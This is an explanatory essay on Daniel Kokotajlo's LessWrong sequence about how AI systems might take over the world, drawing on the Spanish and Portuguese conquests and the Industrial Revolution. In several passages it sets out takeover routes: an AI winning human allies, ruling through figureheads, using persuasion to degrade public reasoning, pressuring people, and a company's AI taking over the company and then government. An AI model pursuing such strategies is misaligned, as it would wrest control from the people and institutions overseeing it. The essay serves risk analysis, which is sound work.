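# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future"

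## What is the sequence about, and what does it mean by an AI takeover?

*Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future* is a sequence of eight posts that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote between August 2019 and August 2021 for LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI. The posts discuss how AI systems might take control of the world, how fast that could happen and how much warning people would get. Kokotajlo argues mostly from history, especially the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century and the Industrial Revolution. In the last post, he instead forecasts the years up to 2026.

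Kokotajlo says he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, and then to OpenAI. He wrote all eight posts in the sequence before joining OpenAI. He quit the company because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast, reports that he resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put millions of dollars of equity at risk. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he set it up to produce the sequel he had promised in the last post of the sequence but never written. His latest scenario,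 *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a 2026 podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, sets out a policy for delaying superintelligence.

He wrote them separately and bundled them afterwards, when he noticed that they shared a theme. This is the order in which he suggests reading them, though he adds that he has no evidence it is the best one:

- *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020): the chance to prevent a takeover may vanish years before the takeover itself.
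- *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (February 2020): small forces with modest advantages have sometimes conquered very large societies quickly.
- *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (a talk of June 2020): the same case again, after Kokotajlo had read some history books, with his overall opinion unchanged.
- *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August 2019): one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world even if AI progress is gradual and many projects share in it.
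- *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021): a key argument of the 2019 post was wrong, and here is a better version.
- *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (November 2020): software that changes people's minds could do decisive damage before any general AI exists.
- *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020): economic growth is a poor gauge of how close the danger is.
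- *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021): a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026.

Kokotajlo thinks the two most important posts are the one on the date of takeover and the one on GDP. He recommends the post on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso to readers who have time for a third.

### The view Kokotajlo was answering

In a comment under the conquistador post, Kokotajlo said he was arguing against a view he had heard from various people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). According to his summary of that view, an entity that wants to take over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore either start out very powerful, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI could grow that fast if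 it went through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and if this happened in only one place. But such an explosion would more likely be spread over much of the world, so no one would grow much faster than everyone else.

The summary is Kokotajlo's, and Grace or Christiano might have qualified it more. The arithmetic shows why the first premise matters so much. An actor with a fifth of the world's power has to grow fourfold relative to everyone else to match their combined power, while an actor with one per cent has to grow ninety-nine-fold. If the premise is true, a small AI project is hardly a candidate for takeover unless something very abrupt happens.

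In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo called this sort of thinking a simplistic model of how a military takeover would work. In the conquest posts, he disputes the premise by pointing to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru with far less than half the power there. In the posts on "soft takeoff", he instead questions whether gradual, widely shared progress would keep everyone evenly matched.

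Takeoff, in this debate, means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In the older picture, which Kokotajlo associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single project builds a single AI that improves itself until no rival is close to it. A slow takeoff, which Kokotajlo's titles call "soft", takes years and involves many projects. He roughly describes it as AI being like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, a slow takeoff would take about eight years at the low multiple and less than ten months at the high one, which is short for a takeoff called "slow".

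A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder, such as a company or a government, to dominate the world if it chose to. An AI takeover is a narrower concept, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of most people. If a government conquered its rivals with perfectly obedient AI, it would have used a decisive strategic advantage, but this would not be an AI takeover.

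One LessWrong reader objected that an AI taking over would have little use for politics, which is slow, and would go straight to self-replicating machines. Another replied that this depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI needs months or years to pass through the human range of ability, there may well be a period in which an AI benefits from gathering resources and security by political means. The conquistador analogy depends on such a period, since Cortés and Pizarro got much of what they wanted through alliances and intrigue.

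### The point of no return

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return. Kokotajlo means the day when people like himself, who work to make AI less dangerous, can no longer do much to reduce the danger. The more obvious date to choose would be the day when AI systems firmly rule the world, order humans about and hold a monopoly on violence. People who want to reduce the risk from AI often ask how soon dangerous systems will come, because a plan that takes fifteen years to work is no good if the matter is settled in ten. Kokotajlo calls his idea obvious but underappreciated, and he wrote this short piece because he kept having to explain it in conversations about careers.

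Suppose AI would take over in 2040, but nobody could stop it after 2032. A student who in 2020 chooses a path that leads to real influence in 2035 would gain that influence five years before the takeover but three years too late to prevent it. Nobody knows either date, so in practice the possibility of being too late lowers the value of slow plans. If there is an even chance that the point of no return comes before a plan produces results, the plan is worth about half what it would otherwise be, and a quicker, less impressive one may be better. For this reason, one reader immediately turned against most plans that involve spending years in graduate school for a credential.

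The argument would matter little if the two dates nearly coincided. So the post gives examples of how they could come apart.

In one scenario, developers have built a superhuman AGI that can act on its own goals, but they still keep it confined. Nobody knows how to align it. Other groups are about to build their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another AI that nobody can trust either could oppose it. The conquest might then take years, but Kokotajlo considers people to have lost before it starts.

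In another example, there is no superhuman system, but many weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy and a slow takeoff has begun. AI capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on AI that any attempt to slow down, or to keep AI out of positions of power, meets too much political opposition to succeed. People in this world wish they had done the safety research earlier or built a political movement while the opposition was still weak.

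In the strangest example, AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but that has been enough to wreck public reasoning in the places that matter. Every question has become tribal, and the factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, so neither governments nor AI companies will listen to a warning. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI have themselves fallen out with each other or become worse at finding the truth.

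Kokotajlo credits the general idea to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. Ord had remarked that for dangers like climate change, whose effects come long after their causes, people should focus on when they can still act rather than on when the disaster happens. Kokotajlo applies this to AI. He later added the correction that AI forecasts should consider only points of no return caused by AI, while a decision about graduate school should also account for others, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

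His examples are sketches, and he doesn't estimate in the post how likely each is. The confined AGI requires a system far beyond anything that existed in 2020, while the entrenched economy requires only ordinary commercial pressure. That also makes the entrenched economy less obviously final, since governments have sometimes acted against rich industries, though late and with great difficulty. It is a point of no return only if AI would get beyond governments' control before they acted.

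### Is there such a date?

The most probing criticism came during LessWrong's yearly review of older posts. A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that something has to be prevented before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it is a fact about somebody's options. If someone drops a one-kilogram ball from a great height, the moment when it becomes too late to keep it from hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 19.6 units is useless after two seconds, and a net twice as strong is useless after four. (The commenter wrote of force, but the arithmetic works for momentum.) It would be odd to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

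The commenter also argued that influence over something as complex as AI development is probably lost through countless events, and that it would be surprising if one of them stood out as the moment when it all went wrong. On this view, someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think that most of that influence had already been lost, some when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. Unlike the day of an actual takeover, the "date" in the post's title is not an event that a historian could date.

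Near the end of the post, Kokotajlo concedes that influence might disappear over several years rather than in one day, and that the loss may have begun years ago. The commenter found this concession too small, because the post treats gradual loss as a possibility to keep in mind when it should be the normal case, with the single date as an approximation. Kokotajlo agreed that the map is not the territory, but replied that most readers already knew this and that the post had always been about the influence of a particular "we". He was willing to label the single date a toy model if the post went further in the review. His definition excludes past losses because it measures from the influence people have now. He defines the point of no return as "when what little influence we have left mostly dries up".

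That last reply has a problem if the decline is smooth. Imagine that a group's influence halves every five years, and let "mostly dries up" mean a fall to a tenth of the present level. Then the point of no return is always about seventeen years away. Someone who asks in 2020 gets 2037, and someone who asks in 2030 gets 2047, so the date never arrives. If we instead measure everything from 2020, the date depends on the fraction we choose. Half the influence is gone by 2025, 90% by 2037 and 99% by 2053, and no fact makes one of these years the real one. Speaking of a date is harmless only if influence drops so suddenly that the different thresholds fall close together.

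The dispute is about whether people lose their influence over the outcome suddenly or gradually, and Kokotajlo's examples differ on this. In the example of the confined AGI with rivals close behind, the loss looks sudden, because there might be only months left to persuade those rivals. With commercial entrenchment and the decay of public debate, it looks gradual.

Forecasts about the point of no return are also much harder to score than forecasts about the first AGI, or even about growth in world output. In a comment he wrote after the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo put a roughly 20% chance on AI bringing about the point of no return within the next five years. He said he would count it against his views if the five years passed and it did not seem to have happened. But it could have happened without anyone being able to tell. In the entrenched economy, people keep lobbying and publishing as before,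 although it is too late for either to work.

If the objection is right, as it seems to be for the slopes at least, the advice about planning needs only a slight change. Each plan has its own last useful starting time, which depends on how long the plan takes, who carries it out and what it is meant to change. A plan is bad if its benefits begin after the relevant decisions are fixed, and we can see that without a single date for the whole world.

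Kokotajlo's remarks on politics fit this version better than they fit the title of his post. When a reader asked about the political movement in his example, he answered that starting one could easily do more harm than good. He preferred to keep AI risk out of mainstream politics for as long as possible, since a politicised issue turns into a fight between two extremes. He thought one could convince people in government on the merits until an organised opposition formed, and that only then would a mass movement become necessary. On that view, quiet persuasion stops working first, perhaps years before public campaigning does, so a single date for both would do little to help anyone choose between them.

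## Do the conquistadors show that a small force can take over a large society?

Kokotajlo's main evidence that a conqueror doesn't need more power than everyone else combined comes from three Iberian expeditions of the early sixteenth century. When he wrote about them in February 2020, he had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject, and he warned at the top of the post that he was no historian.

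### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. By Kokotajlo's account, he fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in Tenochtitlan, an island capital of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace and ruled through him. Because the expedition was illegal, the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the force and took the survivors into his army.

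Cortés returned to a revolt. The Spaniards he had left behind had massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and on 30 June 1520 his army had to fight its way out of the city. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, half the Spaniards and thousands of their native allies died that night. He regrouped in the city-state of Tlaxcala. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side.

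Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was bigger than the Aztec one, but a plague had swept through it and a civil war was just ending. Atahualpa, who had won the war, was curious about the Spaniards and invited them to the town of Cajamarca. According to Macmillan's world history textbook, they ambushed him there, extorted an enormous ransom in gold and executed him. Pizarro then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and the Spaniards governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

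The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers and more support from home than the other two. In 1506 he helped the king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513. Afonso did not try to conquer whole empires, but his enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

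### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains much, but not all, of the conquistadors' success. Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but an Aztec warrior could still kill a man in armour, and powder was scarce. In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo added that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

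Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but he guesses that they would have lacked diplomatic and strategic cunning, which the Europeans had picked up through practice. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The people the Europeans attacked were dealing with such invaders for the first time.

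The post concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly despite four handicaps:

1. It has a minuscule share of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology and cunning are better than its enemies', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the place when it starts.
4. It is disunited. (Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves in the middle of the conquest.)

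If so, an AI might not need swarms of nanobots to take over. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough.

The second item is the most disputed. One reader quoted a professional military historian who said Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. The historian thought a Roman legion able to cross the ocean would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards. He also considered Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo replied that he also thought technology was the main factor, and that he could perhaps be convinced that cunning added nothing.

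Other scholars see a much smaller gap. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the innovations that transformed war within Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states. Kokotajlo's "not by much" holds if the comparison is with nanobots, but it is much less certain by the standards of 1520, at least for the Americas.

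### Whose army was it?

In his general model of conquest, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror defeats rivals one at a time and presents itself as the most natural ruler to rally around. It can start with a very small force because each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight.

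The figures for Tenochtitlan fit this model well. The 1,000 Spaniards made up 1.2% of the army if they had 80,000 allies, and 0.5% if they had 200,000. Cortés's side had grown at least 160-fold in two years, almost entirely by adding non-Spanish allies. Counting those allies, it was about as large as the army it faced, though the estimates overlap so widely that it may have been larger or smaller.

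Historians now treat that coalition as central to the conquest. Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) calls the Aztec defeat impossible without native allies and considers Tlaxcala the most important of them. Tlaxcala had resisted incorporation into the empire for decades, so Cortés had joined forces with an existing enemy state rather than a city that was thinking about rebelling, as Kokotajlo's post describes it. The best-known book on the subject, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, sets out to correct popular beliefs about the conquistadors. SuperSummary's study guide quotes Restall's verdict that they were "by no means the sole conquistadors". Publishers Weekly's review of the book goes further and calls the conquest in many respects a civil war between natives.

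Close to half the military strength in central Mexico was on the winning side, so the case does not show that 500 men with better weapons can beat a much stronger opponent. But it supports Kokotajlo's main point about AI, because Cortés borrowed most of his power instead of owning it or growing it. In the post's AI version, humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

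The argument is weakest on how the Spaniards gained power over their own allies. One reader suggested that the two sides exploited each other, and that the Tlaxcalans found a new way to beat Tenochtitlan but lost the struggle for power that followed. For the conquest to count as a precedent for takeover, Kokotajlo has to explain why they lost that struggle. He was puzzled that the Tlaxcalans had not feared being next, since whatever made the Spaniards useful allies should also have made them frightening. Another reader thought that a small group of outsiders hadn't looked like a long-term threat.

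The Spaniards were also slow to take full control. One commenter, drawing on Restall, pointed out that they did not at first speak the local languages and that for years they ruled through native elites and the existing tribute system. Tlaxcala kept a privileged status. Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by appealing, in effect, to his idea of a point of no return, which here means the moment after which nobody could throw the invaders out. That moment is as hard to date in Mexico as it is for AI.

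### Did disease do the work?

The most persistent objection came from Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong reader, who argued that the American empires fell mainly because of Old World diseases, above all smallpox, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war, and within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Many African societies had immunity to Old World diseases, although by Barnett's account their technology was no better than that of the Incas and Aztecs. He suggested that any lesson AI researchers draw from 1520 should be about pandemics.

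Kokotajlo had two replies. The first was that disease didn't help Afonso. The history blog post *Conquerors* (2016), on Roger Crowley's book of the same name, confirms this. Barnett didn't think it showed much, because Afonso took trading ports and because successful military campaigns are common in history.

The second reply was that if a force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90% of the region's strength, it has still beaten something 1,000 times its size, which is almost as surprising. Barnett objected that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses too. A third commenter suggested a loss of power of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the invaders would face the equivalent of an enemy only ten times their size, and a modest advantage in weapons could explain the result. The disagreement is about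 how much power a society loses as its population falls, and nobody in the discussion had data on that.

The order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo's case. Smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who by then had already made allies and captured the emperor. Kokotajlo also recalled that the first epidemic killed closer to half the population than 90%. That is comparable to the Black Death in Europe, and he predicted that historians would not find small bands of adventurers taking over governments in its aftermath. But Cortés was expelled from the capital, and he won only after smallpox had struck it and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. The disease also struck his allies in Tlaxcala, so it did not harm only one side. In Peru the epidemic came before Pizarro and started the civil war he exploited. Kokotajlo's only reply is that civil wars are common anyway.

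Disease may have mattered more after the victories. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, Kokotajlo wondered whether it had enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate the region after Tenochtitlan fell. If so, disease helps explain how they went from winning a war to lasting control, a step that an AI takeover would also require.

Kokotajlo accepted part of the objection for a while and added a caveat to the post that its claims hold "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, explaining that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. One of those books was Charles Mann's *1493*, and Kokotajlo had reported while reading it that Mann disagreed with him on exactly this point. He thought Mann exaggerated the role of smallpox in the fall of the city, since Cortés still had to fight his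 way in against a huge and determined army.

### Predictions before reading

In the spring of 2020, before starting on a 1,400-page history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find, mostly with probabilities. He did this to guard against reading the facts as support for what he already believed, and he went back afterwards to grade himself. These are the main predictions:

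| Prediction | Confidence | His grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though the book gives no numbers |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The book will show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
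| Cortés had much more relevant information than the Aztec leaders | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics worse than the reverse | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No; horses mattered most |
| A naturally smaller Inca population in a civil war would have given Pizarro just as good a chance | 70% | Yes |
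| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes; he even interviewed Cortés |
| The Incas knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

Few people who argue from historical analogy do anything like this, and some of the results are informative. The last two rows are fairly plain matters of fact, and both support the idea that the invaders had experience the invaded lacked. The result for diplomatic cunning, the most distinctive part of Kokotajlo's explanation, was unclear. He was also surprised by how good Aztec intelligence about Cortés was from the start.

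Kokotajlo's predictions are a weak test of the whole argument. A reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Several predictions were about what Kokotajlo himself would conclude, so he could hardly fail them without changing his mind. All the evidence also came from one book by the historian William Prescott, which Kokotajlo dated to the 1830s but which appeared in the 1840s as two separate works. The title of a review essay by Dyck (2024), *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, suggests how specialists now regard him. One commenter recommended Restall and other modern historians instead. Kokotajlo first answered that they seemed more tendentious than Prescott, who was at least trying to recount events, though he agreed that he should read them. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, in Times Higher Education, criticized Restall for sometimes setting up straw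 men.

Kokotajlo reviewed his post in late 2021 and still endorsed it. He thought the objection about disease had turned out to be "pretty wrong". He wrote that the post had been useful against what he calls the China Argument, which holds that because China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, an AI would have to be far more capable than any person to do it. The conquistadors were his favourite counterexample. But the China Argument also shows the need to explain why forces with modest advantages so seldom take over anything large.

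### The conquests that did not happen

Kokotajlo denies that his cases are cherry-picked. He thinks it is too much of a coincidence that three men from one small region conquered three different areas within a few decades, and he sees few failures to set against them. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean. He also made a small prediction that came true. He expected to find a third conqueror from the same period, went looking, and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of until the morning he began writing.

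But Kokotajlo was looking for a success, so he would not have found the failures. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. With the two American successes, that would be a success rate of 14% to 25%. The estimate is crude, since most of those parties never met an empire, but it is compatible with the post's claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible. Estimating how likely they are would require a full list of attempts, which nobody in the discussion compiled.

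Europeans also met societies they did not conquer. A commenter with a background in the newer historical work pointed out that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were already fragmented. The Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China, and had only a tenuous hold on a few East African ports. Another reader gave cases in Africa and Brazil where local people played Europeans off against each other, and where the lack of a central government made a quick takeover impossible.

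Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* makes this argument more generally. According to London Review Bookshop's summary, he attributes European expansion to disease in the Americas, deference towards strong African and Asian states, and control of seas that land-based powers did not much care about. The New York Journal of Books review stresses how small the expeditions were and how much they relied on local allies. StrategyPage's review notes that Europeans built large land empires in this period only in the Americas, while the Ottomans, the Mughals and others were building their own elsewhere. On this account, Afonso took an opportunity that neighbouring powers had left open, so he is a weaker precedent for conquering a society that resists.

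So the quick conquests happened where the newcomers could seize a central government at the top, many of its subjects and neighbours hated it, and nobody knew what the newcomers would do. Kokotajlo partly accepts that this last condition mattered. When the American commander Matthew Perry arrived to force Japan open in the 1850s, the Japanese government had already heard about the expedition from the Dutch, and its leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan then modernised without being conquered, although the technological gap was probably at least as large as in Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the lack of an experience gap was probably a factor, though perhaps not the main one.

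### How AI systems differ from conquistadors

Some critics doubt that an AI could win the human allies the analogy depends on. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence and a record of success, that a system communicating by text or video would struggle to inspire such loyalty, and that a human front man might turn on the AI. Kokotajlo answered that many people in history have ruled through figureheads, that people do get attached to AI systems, and that future systems would learn social skills by chatting with millions of users.

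It has also become harder for an invading army to grow from one victory to the next. A commenter explained that early armies could take their supplies from the country they invaded, while a modern army needs fuel, precision ammunition and spare parts that it cannot pillage. Kokotajlo suggested American-backed coups as a modern counterpart to the conquistadors, since a few agents with better information and a powerful state behind them ally with local factions, though he admitted that the example was less clear. An AI would have supply problems too, because it would depend on people for chips and electricity, at least at first.

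Cortés could also threaten people with a distant empire and its reinforcements, even when the reinforcements were coming to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could make a similar threat by telling people, perhaps truthfully, that any other AI they built would give them the same advice, so they might as well cooperate with this one.

The conquistadors' advantage in experience is harder to apply to AI, because no AI will have practised taking over the world. Kokotajlo can only suggest that greater intelligence might substitute for it. People also build these systems and can test them before release, which gives them a chance to prepare that Atahualpa never had. The AI may still have the advantage in information. Kokotajlo imagined one that had worked out only a few facts about its creators from inside its training environment, much as Cortés set out with rumours of a rich empire. The language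 models developed since then are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they start with far more information about people than Cortés had about Mexico.

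## What does the Industrial Revolution suggest about technological leads and economic warning signs?

Cortés started with better weapons than his enemies, and an AI project would also need some advantage to start from. In two of the sequence's arguments, Kokotajlo disputed conclusions that some people had drawn from Paul Christiano's remark that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. They had concluded that rivals would always be close behind any leader, and that an economic boom would warn people before the real danger came. Kokotajlo accepted the remark itself for the sake of argument.

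### How large a lead is enough?

In the 2019 post, Kokotajlo estimates that a country would have needed a lead of about 30 years to conquer the world at some point in the last 300 years. He borrows the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that on several occasions the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier, and gives the example of sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the 30-year lead shrinks to between 3 years and 0.3 years (less than four months).

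Readers questioned the 30-year figure. One thought the German tanks would run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not supply them. The same reader pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe first and used its industry, but he wasn't sure what to make of Afghanistan. Another reader objected that the figure comes from great powers, which are already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés started out even smaller relative to Mexico.

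Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how a project could build up such a lead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most hoarded ideas has the most ideas in total, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. A project with more ideas also makes faster progress, so the gap grows. The model was his reply to people who said that a would-be conqueror had to out-innovate everyone else combined.

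Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from one AI project. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. He put at 30% or more the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in the kind of future Christiano describes.

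### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo found the error while preparing a better version of the post. Suppose the world produces 10 ideas a year. A 3-year lead is then 30 hoarded ideas, and the 30-year lead that conquest requires is 300. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the world produces 100 ideas a year. The required lead falls to 3 years, as the 2019 post said, but that is still 300 ideas. The project's 30 ideas are now a lead of only 0.3 years, so it is just as far from conquest as before.

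Kokotajlo had argued that a project's lead would grow and that it would be enough, but he measured the lead in ideas for the first claim and in years for the second. He compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, like the lead in ideas, but they stay three seconds apart. A real project gets most of its ideas from public research, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

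In the example, an eight-year takeoff at 100 ideas a year produces 800 ideas. To go from 30 hoarded ideas to 300, the leader would have to discover about a third of those 800 itself and keep them all secret, while its rivals hoarded nothing.

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument and recommended that LessWrong leave the post out of its review of the best writing of 2019. He gave up his reason for expecting a lead to last, but still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such a takeoff and that leads of that size are fairly common. He also still thought a company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff. The 30% figure is close to the third in the example, although he didn't derive it this way.

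Kokotajlo also agreed with a reader that spying and leaking might not speed up as much as technology does, which would make hoarding it easier than it was in the nineteenth century. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it. This would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company.

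### How far ahead are the leaders in 2026?

The gaps between the top companies are short. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks (0.13 years). That is less than half of Kokotajlo's minimum, which assumes that everything moves 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

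The corrected model predicts that leads measured in time will shrink as progress speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, GPT-4's one-year lead would have shrunk to about five months. Even the longest lead since then was shorter than that, so rivals must also have been catching up for other reasons.

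The gap between countries is larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by at most 14 months. By Kokotajlo's rule, seven months would be enough if technology were moving about 50 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

His other yardstick was 400 Elo points. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 in a ranking where people vote on which model's answer is better. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of the votes. Because the ranking rates chatbots, it is weak evidence of who would win a war.

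All these figures probably understate the lead that matters. They compare models that the public can use, so they leave out any better system that a company keeps to itself. Public tests may also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones, but *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate this gap by almost a factor of two.

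Hoarding inventions for a long time looks harder to fund now than it did in 2019. Christiano had objected that a company that sells its inventions can spend the proceeds on more research, so a company that hoards them falls behind. Kokotajlo offered DeepMind as a counterexample, since it was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he conceded that in a very fast-growing economy, backers who could afford the leading project one year might be unable to afford it the next, unless a government paid for it out of taxes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which is about as much every nine days as DeepMind was losing in a year.

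### Would an economic boom come first?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by around 3%. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore see several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever sustained, and they could hardly miss it before the first one-year doubling.

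*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against using GDP this way, and against inferring from ordinary growth figures that transformative AI must be many years off. Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return instead. He argues that better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but that the two may come from different abilities, which take different amounts of time to have an effect.

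Suppose AI that can transform manufacturing arrives in 2030 and takes six years to show up in world output. AI that can manipulate a government arrives in 2032 and needs only one year to do so. The danger then comes in 2033 and the boom in 2036, even though the economically useful system arrived first. Anyone who expects the danger and the boom at the same time has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

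Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. To automate millions of jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the workers, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction. New products can spread slowly because they need factories and established firms defend their markets, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it never shows up in growth. And at first, an AI might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the small group of people who warn about it, as many respected humans would already be advising.

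He gives no probabilities for these stories, and one could write a similar list in which the boom comes before the point of no return. He acknowledges that the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on growth as a warning sign, but it gives less support to his stronger claim, repeated in his later review of the post, that the point of no return will probably come first.

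### Slow in what sense?

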